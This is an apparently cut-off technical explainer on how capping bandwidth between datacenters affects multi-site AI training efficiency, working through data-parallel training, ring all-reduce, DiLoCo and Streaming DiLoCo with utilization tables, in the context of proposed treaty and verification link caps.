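# How much training efficiency is lost when bandwidth between AI datacenters is restricted

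## What datacenters exchange when they train one model together

Multi-site training means training one AI model on chips in several datacenters at once. A site here is one datacenter or campus whose chips share a fast internal network. Developers spread a run over several sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electric power in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the largest runs of that year at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across multiple datacenters, although the distances between the buildings are not public. During training, the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model over links much slower than the networks inside them.

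The efficiency lost to those slow links matters for regulation as well as for engineering. If governments capped the size of single sites, a developer could get around the cap by joining several small ones. Researchers have therefore proposed adding a link cap, an upper limit on bandwidth in bits per second. Whether the link cap would constrain anyone depends on how much efficiency is lost over a slow link. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run split over 20 datacenters. A state determined to break an agreement could afford the split if it made the run 30% more expensive, but far fewer states could if it made the run ten times as expensive. Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* called it "hard to say how much efficiency is lost, exactly". The question is how much a frontier-scale run would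 lose at a given link speed.

Published proposals put the cap at different levels. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fixed pods of chips with fast connections inside and very little bandwidth to the outside, or alternatively an adjustable ceiling on total bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit between individual servers that was low enough to obstruct training but high enough for a finished model to answer users. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA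 H100 chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the combined bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they work on tasks together over a network. The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because AI hardware normally uses faster links and almost no home has one that fast.

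A bandwidth cap between whole sites applies the same idea at a larger scale and faces the same objection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to newer training methods that achieve similar results with much less bandwidth. According to Kryś and colleagues, such methods, including DiLoCo, often cut synchronization by as much as a factor of 500.

### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Training computes the gradient to guide this adjustment. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the prediction error changes as that parameter changes.

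In each training step, the model processes a set of text samples called a batch, and the chips compute the gradient over it. An optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, then updates every parameter. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, had batches of up to 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025). Steps are slow at the largest scale, and a normal one takes about 20 seconds on Meta's clusters, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

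Developers could reduce the number of exchanges by training in fewer steps with larger batches. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the gradient, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra precision does little to reduce the number of steps needed.

### Averaging gradients across sites

In data-parallel training, each site typically holds a replica, a full working copy of the model. *Large-Scale Distributed Training*, a Stanford lecture (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), describes the procedure for single chips, and it works the same way for whole sites. All M replicas start each step with identical parameters. Each takes a share of the batch, measures the error on it and computes a local gradient. The replicas then average their gradients, and each applies that average to its own copy, so they are identical again at the start of the next step. Engineers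 call the averaging operation an all-reduce. Every participant puts in a list of numbers and gets back the sum (or the average) of all the lists.

Nothing gets lost in the averaging, because gradients are linear. Write W for the parameters, let each replica process b samples, and let ℓ(x<sub>ij</sub>, W) stand for the error on sample j at replica i. The gradient of the average error L over the whole batch is then

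$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\frac{\partial \ell(x_{ij},W)}{\partial W}\right]$$

Replica i can compute the bracketed term alone, and the all-reduce computes the outer average. Apart from rounding, the result equals the gradient that a single site would compute on the same M × b samples. So plain data-parallel training over a slow link produces the same model as training in one place, but takes longer.

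Datacenters training one model together exchange one number per parameter, usually in 16 bits. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate a gradient of about 10.7 Tbit, which a participant has to both send and receive at every step.

### Why single layers stay inside a site

A frontier model is far too big for one chip, so the chips inside a site also divide the model itself. The most demanding way to do this is tensor parallelism, which cuts single layers into slices and gives each chip one slice. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), describes the traffic this creates. Each chip needs intermediate results from the other chips before it can compute its slice, and the chips have to combine their outputs afterwards. Each layer therefore requires two exchanges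 on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, and the next calculation can't start until each exchange has finished. In a model with 80 layers, that is 320 waits for each trip forward and back. If the chips were separated by 1,000 km of fiber, the signal's travel time alone would add at least 1.6 seconds to each trip.

The amount of data tensor parallelism moves is a bigger problem than the waiting it causes. It moves intermediate results, whose size grows with the number of tokens in the batch, while data parallelism moves gradients, whose size depends only on the model. In the chapter's simplified formulas, the ratio of the first to the second is the batch size in tokens divided by the width of the model's feed-forward layers. For Meta's LLaMA-3 70B, with a width of about 30,000 and a batch of 2 million tokens, tensor parallelism would move about 67 times as much data as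 data parallelism.

Only the fastest connections can handle that. According to Fei-Fei and colleagues, each chip in the cluster Meta built for Llama 3 connects to the seven others in its server at 7,200 Gbit/s and to the rest of its 3,072-chip pod at 400 Gbit/s. Speeds across the full cluster of 24,576 chips are lower still.

Gradient averaging tolerates slow connections far better. It happens once per step, and most of it can run in the background, because chips can send the gradient for the last layer while they compute the gradients for earlier layers. This is why Salpekar and colleagues keep all the chips of a replica inside one datacenter and let only the averaging between replicas cross between datacenters. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same layout as common in production. Pipeline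 parallelism is an intermediate option that keeps each layer whole and places different layers on different chips. It moves little data, but chips late in the pipeline sit idle until they receive results from earlier ones, unless engineers schedule the work very carefully.

### Bandwidth and latency

Two properties of a link determine how long an exchange takes. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Latency is the delay before the first bit arrives. Roughly,

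$$\text{transfer time} \approx \text{latency} + \frac{\text{data to send}}{\text{bandwidth}}$$

Developers can buy more bandwidth by lighting more fibers, but they mostly have to accept the latency, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through ordinary glass fiber. Inside a rack of servers, the delay is microseconds.

For a large model, transmitting the data takes far longer than the latency. Over a 1,000 km link at 25 Gbit/s, the latency is 5 milliseconds, but transmitting the 10.7 Tbit gradient of DeepSeek-R1 takes more than seven minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for a training step of such a model. At 1 Tbit/s, the same transfer would take 10.7 seconds, with the latency unchanged. A limit on bandwidth therefore slows ordinary data-parallel training much more than distance does.

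Distance still slows transfers indirectly. When data from a distant datacenter arrives while the chips at the destination are exchanging data with each other, switches overflow and drop packets, and the sender can't detect the loss until a signal travels all the way back. Scazzariello and colleagues simulated such a collision on a link with 5 milliseconds of latency, and a transfer that should have taken 19.8 milliseconds took 32.5. Dividing the amount of data by nominal bandwidth therefore somewhat underestimates the transfer time.

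### Loss, compute and data

Evaluation loss is the usual measure for comparing a model trained over a slow link with one trained in a single place. It is the model's average prediction error on text that it did not see in training. The error for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

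Two rules of thumb connect loss to the size of a run. The first gives the training compute:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes four. How To Scale Your Model applies this to LLaMA-3 70B, whose 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

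The second rule gives the token budget:

$$D = 20N$$

The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter goes back to Hoffmann and colleagues, who asked which split between model size and data gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Research on low-bandwidth training still uses it. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), for example, trains models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens each. Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With D = 20N, this becomes C = 120N², so compute alone determines the size of the model. At the 10^24 FLOP of the MIRI treaty, N is about 91 billion and D about 1.8 trillion. A run with 100 times the compute has a model, and so a gradient, only ten times as large.

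Developers depart from the second rule in two ways, which have opposite effects on traffic. First, they train smaller models on more data, because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI counts up to 480 tokens per active parameter in recent open models. At that ratio, a model trained with the same compute is about a fifth the size the rule predicts, and its gradient is proportionally shorter.

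Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, but the gradient covers all of them. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters out of 2 trillion, so its gradient is about seven times as long as that of a dense model with the same compute per token.

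### Idle chips and lost learning

A slow link can make training less efficient in two ways. The first is the throughput penalty. If the sites average their gradients at every step, the chips finish their share of the batch and then wait for the network. This lowers compute utilization, the share of time that the chips spend computing, but does not change the finished model. The penalty adds to the inefficiency that any large cluster has. Fei-Fei and colleagues call it good if more than 30% of the chips' theoretical speed goes into useful arithmetic, and excellent if more than 40% does.

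The other option is to send less data, either by averaging the replicas only occasionally or by compressing the gradients. The chips stay busy, but the replicas drift apart between exchanges or work from inexact information, so the model learns less from each unit of compute. This quality penalty appears only in the evaluation loss, not in utilization measurements. Because a developer under a bandwidth cap can trade lower utilization for a larger quality penalty, high utilization alone is little evidence of how much training efficiency the cap has removed.

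*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small experiment that incurred both penalties. Three supercomputers with different hardware and network connections trained one small language model together, exchanging updates once every 1,000 steps. Communication added only 6% overhead, but after 20,000 steps the model had a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a centralized baseline, a difference of about 0.21 in loss. The infrequent exchanges may not account for the whole gap, since the sites also differed in hardware and job scheduling.

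## Estimating idle time when sites synchronize at every step

When sites average their gradients at every step, the only efficiency loss is idle time. The amount depends on how long each gradient exchange takes compared with the computation in one step.

### How long an exchange takes

Developers commonly average gradients with a ring all-reduce. Imagine M sites in a ring, each of which cuts its gradient into M equal pieces. Every site sends one piece to the next site, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After M − 1 rounds, each site holds the finished total for one piece, and another M − 1 rounds carry the totals to everyone. A site sends 1/M of a gradient in each round, so the exchange takes

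$$E \approx \frac{2(M-1)}{M}\cdot\frac{N\,b}{B} + \text{latency}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits per gradient entry (usually 16), and B is the rate at which a site can send data, in bits per second. M is the number of sites, not chips, because the chips in each site first add up their gradients over its internal network. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) gives the same expression as a lower bound, so no other way of routing an exact average would be faster.

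With two sites, the first factor is 1, so each site sends its gradient once. The factor is 1.875 for 16 replicas (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy et al., 2026, *SPICE*) and never exceeds 2, so going from two sites to many at most doubles the data each site sends.

If the chips stop computing during the exchange, utilization is the step time S (computation only) divided by the total:

$$U_{\text{no overlap}} = \frac{S}{S+E}$$

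If the whole exchange can run behind computation, chips wait only when the exchange takes longer than the step:

$$U_{\text{full overlap}} = \frac{S}{\max(S,E)}$$

Real runs fall between the two formulas, which differ most when the exchange takes as long as the step. In that case, the first gives 50% and the second 100%.

### A model with 405 billion parameters

This example assumes two sites, a step time of 26 seconds and a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. With 16-bit gradients, each site's gradient is 405 billion × 16 bits, or 6.48 Tbit. Latency is too small to matter here.

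| Link speed | Exchange time | Utilization, no overlap | Utilization, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 64.8 s | 29% | 40% |
| 1 Tbit/s | 6.5 s | 80% | about 100% |
| 10 Tbit/s | 0.65 s | 98% | about 100% |

A run that would take 100 days at a single site would take between 249 and 349 days with 100 Gbit/s between sites. At 1 Tbit/s it would take at most 125 days. At 25 Gbit/s, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, the chips would compute for 9% to 10% of the time, so the run would last 10 to 11 times as long as at a single site.

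### Why simulated requirements are about half as high

Charles and colleagues also published the link speed that ordinary data-parallel training needs for a given utilization. These are their figures, in Gbit/s, with the no-overlap formula's answer for 50% added in the last column:

| Model | Step time | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | Formula, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 0.8 s | 104.8 | 184.2 | 222.3 | 222.3 | 390.7 | 200 |
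| Llama 3, 405 billion | 26 s | 126.5 | 222.3 | 268.3 | 323.8 | 323.8 | 249 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 20 s | 323.8 | 569.0 | 686.6 | 686.6 | over 1,000 | 537 |

The formula gives a bandwidth requirement nearly twice as high as the simulation does for the first two models, and about 1.7 times as high for DeepSeek-V3. The simulated figures come from a simulator that Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) built for *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. It represents a training step as a network of tasks, with separate tasks for each layer's forward pass, backward pass and gradient exchange, so exchanges can run alongside computation. This overlap probably explains the lower requirement.

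The way the requirements rise along each row supports this. Without overlap, going from 50% to 80% utilization means cutting the exchange from a full step time to a quarter of one, which takes four times the bandwidth. Reaching 90% takes nine times. In the Llama row, the increases are only 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold, close to the 1.6-fold and 1.8-fold that full overlap predicts. Eight-bit gradients would also have halved the figures for 50%, but the fourfold and ninefold increases would have remained. (Those steep increases do appear, almost in full, in the rows for DiLoCo, where replicas stop and wait for infrequent exchanges.)

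In the simulation, part of the exchange must continue during the next step's forward pass, because overlap with the backward pass alone would require more than the simulated 126.5 Gbit/s for Llama. The forward pass takes about a third of the computation, or 8.7 of Llama's 26 seconds. At 50% utilization the whole step lasts 52 seconds, which would leave 43.3 seconds for the exchange and require 150 Gbit/s. With full overlap, the formula gives 125 Gbit/s for Llama and 268 for DeepSeek-V3. The simulated figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 323.8, probably because of rounding. The simulated speeds lie on a grid with points about 21% apart, so a requirement slightly above 268.3 is rounded up to 323.8.

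Assuming full overlap is too optimistic near the top of the range. Under that assumption, Llama would reach 100% at 249 Gbit/s, but in the simulation it needs 323.8 Gbit/s to reach 95%. One obstacle to full overlap is that the backward pass finishes the first layer's gradient last, while the next forward pass needs that layer first, so no computation can overlap with the exchange of that gradient.

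The simulation is favorable to data-parallel training in other ways. Douillard and colleagues took the Llama and DeepSeek step times from those models' technical reports, choosing the most charitable estimates, and left out bandwidth limits inside each site. The results match a traffic factor of 1, the value for two sites, so a run over many sites would need up to twice the listed bandwidth. For planning, the table gives a reasonable lower estimate of the bandwidth a run needs, and the no-overlap formula gives a cautious upper estimate.

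### Batch size and step time

The step time is itself a result of choices that developers make. If a batch has T tokens and all the sites together perform F useful operations per second, a step takes 6NT/F seconds. Setting the exchange time equal to the step time, and ignoring latency, gives the link speed at which a perfectly overlapped exchange just fits:

$$B_{\text{fit}} = \frac{2(M-1)}{M}\cdot\frac{b\,F}{6\,T}$$

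The number of parameters cancels out because a larger dense model has a longer gradient but also proportionally more computation per step. The result therefore depends on the speed of the chips relative to the size of the batch. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives the same relationship in terms of computation per byte exchanged, which grows in proportion to the tokens per step. For a mixture of experts, the formula needs an extra factor, the ratio of total to active parameters. Douillard and colleagues count 35 billion active parameters in DeepSeek-V3, which makes this factor about 19.

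Doubling the number of chips without changing the batch halves the step time and doubles the bandwidth requirement. In the 405-billion-parameter example, utilization at 1 Tbit/s without overlap would fall from 80% to 67%. Doubling the batch too would restore utilization to 80%, but this is worthwhile only up to the critical batch size. A developer with capped bandwidth could also use fewer chips and accept a longer run. With half the chips, each step takes twice as long and the same link gives better utilization, but training speed still can't exceed the limit set by the link.

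Larger runs need faster links. Epoch AI relies on a finding by Bergsma and colleagues that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 100 times the compute has ten times the tokens and a critical batch about 3.2 times as large. To finish in the same number of days, its chips must together compute 100 times as fast. The larger batch gives them 3.2 times as many tokens to process between synchronizations, so the link speed needed rises about 32-fold.

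### When latency matters

A signal takes 43.2 milliseconds to travel through fiber from the US east coast to the west coast and back, according to Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) in *Multi-Datacenter Training*. That is less than 0.2% of a 26-second step. Sending the 6.48 Tbit gradient that quickly would require 150 Tbit/s, so latency can be ignored under any cap of a few Tbit/s or less.

Patel and colleagues nevertheless expect latency to become the main limit in the long run. Most of the cost of a fiber route lies in permits and trenching, so laying 1,000 fiber pairs costs only slightly more than laying 200, while the latency stays the same. In their own example, however, bandwidth is still the larger limit. A model of about 100 trillion parameters with 32 bits each would take 0.64 seconds to send at 5 Pbit/s (5,000 Tbit/s), about 15 times the coast-to-coast round trip. Their argument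 also assumes that developers can buy more bandwidth, which a legal cap would prevent.

### A 10-gigawatt run without a cap

Epoch AI worked out what synchronizing at every step would require at a scale well beyond the runs of 2025. Its design spreads 10 gigawatts of power over 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect them in a ring. The hypothetical model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active. Training it on 2,000 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

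The extrapolated critical batch size for this much data is 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps. Finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds per step. Epoch AI limited each exchange to 5% of that time, about 250 milliseconds, and assumed the worst case, in which communication does not overlap with computation.

The design meets the limit by connecting neighboring sites at 6 Pbit/s in each direction, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable across the Atlantic. The gradient is about 1.15 Pbit, and because each site sends in both directions around the ring, each link carries slightly less than that per step. Transmission takes about 190 milliseconds and latency adds 24, for a total that Epoch AI rounds to 220 milliseconds. Utilization is about 96%, and the run takes at most five days longer than at a single site.

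Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for installing fiber and $120 million for switches. Building the datacenters would cost about $90 billion, so the network adds less than 1%. The estimate excludes the delay and effort of getting permits in many states and the extra points of failure in a long network. Even so, bandwidth seems cheap for a developer who is free to buy it.

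With overlap, the exchange could take the full 4.8 seconds and would need only about 230 Tbit/s per link, 26 times less than planned. A cap of 1 Tbit/s per link would stretch each exchange to about 18 minutes, and the 100-day run would last about 63 years, with or without overlap. The same link speed caused almost no slowdown in training the 405-billion-parameter model, so a fixed cap restricts synchronization at every step much more severely as runs grow.

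Home internet connections are thousands of times slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over 60 Mbit/s uploads, a typical consumer speed. With many participants, the traffic factor is close to 2, so each would send 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits per step, which would take about 8 days. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 steps. The exchanges would therefore take about 5,000 years, while the computation, at 20 seconds per step, would take 54 days.

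## Sending updates less often: DiLoCo and its streaming version

Developers who can't get a faster link can use the one they have less often. Each site trains its own replica of the model for many steps without contacting the others, and then the sites combine their updates. The number of steps between exchanges is the synchronization interval, H.

### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Researchers have invented this idea several times, and Charles and colleagues trace it to a 1993 paper by Mangasarian and Solodov. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for training models on phones without collecting users' data. Each phone trains on its own data, and a server averages the resulting parameters. This method, called federated averaging, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronizing at every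 step.

This procedure is also called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, which subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that local SGD can learn as much per gradient as synchronized training while reducing the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, which would be 1,000 for a run of a million steps. The proof covers only convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest point. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so developers have to find a workable interval between exchanges by experiment.

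*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) added a second optimizer. The server treats the average change in the parameters as if it were a gradient and applies its own optimizer to it, rather than just averaging the parameters. In *DiLoCo* (short for Distributed Low-Communication), Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) brought this design to language models, with hundreds of steps between synchronizations.

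### One round of DiLoCo

1. All replicas start from the same shared parameters.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which adjusts the step size of each parameter to that parameter's recent gradients. No data crosses between sites.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its outer gradient.
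4. The sites average their outer gradients with an all-reduce.
5. Each site applies the outer optimizer to the average. This outer step gives every site the same new parameters, and the next round starts from them.

Write W<sub>t</sub> for the shared parameters at the start of round t, and W<sub>t</sub><sup>(i)</sup> for the parameters of replica i after its H inner steps. The average outer gradient is

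$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(W_t - W_t^{(i)}\right)$$

The outer optimizer is SGD with Nesterov momentum. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, write its two updates as

$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + \Delta_t$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\left(\beta u_t + \Delta_t\right)$$

Here u is the momentum, a running total of outer gradients that starts at zero and in which older gradients count for less. The factor β sets how slowly a gradient's contribution shrinks, and η is the outer learning rate. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues settled on β = 0.9 and η = 0.7.

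Suppose two replicas train a model with a single parameter, which starts at 10. After H inner steps, the parameter is 8.8 in the first replica and 9.2 in the second. Their outer gradients are 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1. The momentum is then also 1, and the outer step subtracts 0.7 × (0.9 × 1 + 1) = 1.33. Both replicas restart from 8.67, further from the starting value than either had reached.

In the second round, suppose the outer gradients are 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The momentum becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the outer step subtracts 0.7 × (0.9 × 1.4 + 0.5) = 1.232, so the third round starts from 7.438. The replicas moved by 0.5 on average, but the shared parameter moved more than twice as far because of the momentum from the first round. If the average outer gradient stayed the same every round, the outer step would grow to η/(1 − β) = 7 times that gradient. If the replicas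 moved in opposite directions, their outer gradients would cancel.

Each replica also keeps AdamW's running averages between rounds. Douillard and colleagues tried exchanging these as well, which triples the traffic, and found no significant improvement.

### What the outer optimizer contributes

With η = 1 and β = 0, the outer step reduces to a plain average of the replicas, which is local SGD. In the 2023 experiments, plain averaging performed poorly, as did Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies. Nesterov momentum worked best.

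The theory behind this choice is incomplete. An outer gradient is the difference between two sets of parameters, and in general it is not the gradient of any function. Sharma and colleagues worked out exactly when the outer step is stable in a simplified model. They found that higher momentum reduces how much noise the step can tolerate, and that the number of replicas needed for stability can grow exponentially with H. A developer who lengthens the interval therefore has to retune the outer settings. Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate depends on H and the number of replicas but hardly at all on model size, so developers can tune it on small models before a large run.

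The outer optimizer also complicates comparisons with ordinary training, because it helps even when there is only one site. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, applied it to single-site runs of up to 10^23 FLOP at Meta. The resulting models matched ordinarily trained ones that used 1.5 to 2.5 times the compute. In their tests, DiLoCo did best with a single replica. A comparison of multi-site DiLoCo with plain data-parallel training therefore mixes the gain from the outer optimizer with the loss from infrequent exchanges. A single-site developer can use the outer optimizer too, so the fair baseline for a bandwidth cap is a single-site run that uses it.

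### Average traffic and peak traffic

DiLoCo divides the average traffic by H, but each exchange is as large as before, because an outer gradient, like an ordinary one, has one entry per parameter. For example, if the model with 405 billion parameters and a step time of 26 seconds is trained at two sites with H = 100, each site computes for 2,600 seconds, or 43 minutes, and then sends 6.48 Tbit. Spread over those 43 minutes, the traffic would average only 2.5 Gbit/s.

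Basic DiLoCo can't spread it that way. The outer gradient does not exist until the last inner step, and the next round can't begin until the exchange has finished. Over a 2.5 Gbit/s link the chips would compute for 43 minutes and then wait for 43 minutes. Utilization is

$$U = \frac{HS}{HS+E}$$

where S is the step time and E the exchange time. To keep the wait down to one step time, the developer would still need 249 Gbit/s, the speed at which ordinary data-parallel training fits its exchange into a step. The peak requirement has not changed, and a link cap applies to the peak. Capacity that goes unused while the chips compute is lost.

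*OpenDiLoCo* (2024), from the company Prime Intellect, describes a small run with this uneven pattern. Prime Intellect trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters at four sites in Canada, Finland and two US states, over links of 127 to 935 Mbit/s. With H = 500, the sites worked alone for about 67.5 minutes, then exchanged data for 300 seconds. The exchanges took 6.9% of the training time. At 16 bits per parameter, each site would have sent about 88 Mbit/s during an exchange, but only 6 Mbit/s averaged over the cycle.

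### Simulated link speeds

Charles and colleagues ran their simulator for DiLoCo as well as for data-parallel training. These are the link speeds it gave for each level of compute utilization, in Gbit/s:

| Model | H | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 10 | 16.0 | 49.4 | 86.8 | 152.6 | 222.3 |
| | 50 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 23.3 | 41.0 | 126.5 |
| | 100 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 86.8 |
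| | 300 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 10 | 19.3 | 72.0 | 126.5 | 184.2 | 268.3 |
| | 50 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 28.1 | 59.6 | 184.2 |
| | 100 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 126.5 |
| | 300 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 10 | 49.4 | 152.6 | 268.3 | 390.7 | 686.6 |
| | 50 | 7.5 | 33.9 | 72.0 | 126.5 | 390.7 |
| | 100 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 41.0 | 72.0 | 268.3 |
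| | 300 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 28.1 | 126.5 |

At H = 300, two sites could train the 405-billion-parameter model at 50% utilization over a link of about 0.7 Gbit/s, which a home fiber connection can provide. Data-parallel training needs 126.5 Gbit/s for the same utilization, about 180 times as much. The formula above gives 0.83 Gbit/s, so the simulated figure of 0.7 Gbit/s is plausible.

The saving is much smaller for a developer who wants the chips busy nearly all the time. At 99% utilization, H = 300 lowers the requirement only from 323.8 to 59.6 Gbit/s, because the whole exchange has to fit into about 1% of the run.

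At 25 Gbit/s, the chips would be busy more than 90% of the time with H = 100 and more than 95% with H = 300, compared with about 10% if they synchronized at every step.

### Exchanging the model in fragments

Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, lowers peak traffic by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanging them at staggered times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites would exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic stays the same, but each burst is smaller. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so each burst is an eighth of the size of a full-model exchange.

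Each fragment's three layers come from different depths of the model, because exchanging several early layers together would delay the next forward pass.

Fragments also save memory. DiLoCo needs about two thirds more memory than data-parallel training, because each site stores the shared parameters and the momentum as well as its own replica. With fragments, a site can keep most of this extra data in cheaper memory outside the AI chips until it is needed. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this reduces the extra memory needed on the chips to about 2%.

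### Training while a fragment travels

Streaming DiLoCo also lets a replica continue its inner steps while it exchanges a fragment's outer gradient. When the averaged gradient arrives a few steps later, the replica applies the outer step to the copy of the fragment that it saved at the last exchange. Its own version of the fragment has changed in the meantime, so it mixes that version with the updated copy, for example in equal parts.

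In the one-parameter example, suppose the replicas move from 8.8 and 9.2 to 8.7 and 9.1 while the data is traveling. The outer step still gives 8.67. Averaging each replica's new value with 8.67 puts the replicas at 8.685 and 8.885, which only halves the gap between them. Developers therefore keep the shared copy as the finished model. In one test, its evaluation loss was 2.67, compared with 2.77 for a single replica.

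The disadvantage of overlapping communication with computation is staleness, meaning that an update is already some steps old when a replica applies it. Douillard and colleagues found that overlaps of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. They recommend at most five, because longer overlaps brought little further gain in utilization for a 100-billion-parameter model.

This tolerance seems to depend on exchanging the parameters in fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a five-step overlap on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but exchanged all the parameters at once. Training diverged after about 900 steps under one group of settings and about 500 under another. Some methods delay the update by an entire round, which gives the exchange H steps to finish. *LACCO* (2026) reports that the resulting staleness can slow learning. One remedy is to replace each replica's own outdated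 contribution with its newest outer gradient, so that only the contributions from other sites are stale.

Simulations by Douillard and colleagues separate the effect of fragments from that of overlap. These are the required link speeds in Gbit/s for a model with 100 billion parameters, a step time of 4.9 seconds and, for the three DiLoCo versions, H = 100:

| Method | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
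| Data-parallel | 184.2 | 390.7 | 471.5 |
| DiLoCo | 3.0 | 23.3 | 184.2 |
| DiLoCo with fragments | 2.4 | 9.1 | 19.3 |
| DiLoCo with fragments and overlap | 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Sending updates in fragments while computation continues makes little difference to the bandwidth needed for 50% utilization, but it cuts the bandwidth needed for 99% by a factor of 35, to 5.2 Gbit/s. That is not far above the average traffic of 3.3 Gbit/s, since each site has to send 1.6 Tbit every 490 seconds. Going below that average at full utilization would require a longer interval between updates or fewer bits per number.

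Douillard and colleagues also shortened each exchanged number to four bits. They estimate that training a model with a billion parameters on 25 billion tokens would then take 0.88 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth and 109 hours for data-parallel training over the same link. In all these versions the replicas still have to wait for one another, so one slow site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) aims to remove this problem.

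### How the cost moves from throughput to quality

If exchanges run entirely behind computation, chips wait only when the link needs more than H steps to carry one full set of outer gradients. The shortest interval that keeps them busy is

$$H_{\min} = \frac{2(M-1)}{M}\cdot\frac{N\,b}{B\,S}$$

with N parameters, b bits per entry, M sites, and a link speed of B bits per second. For two sites training the 405-billion-parameter model, this is 249 divided by the link speed in Gbit/s:

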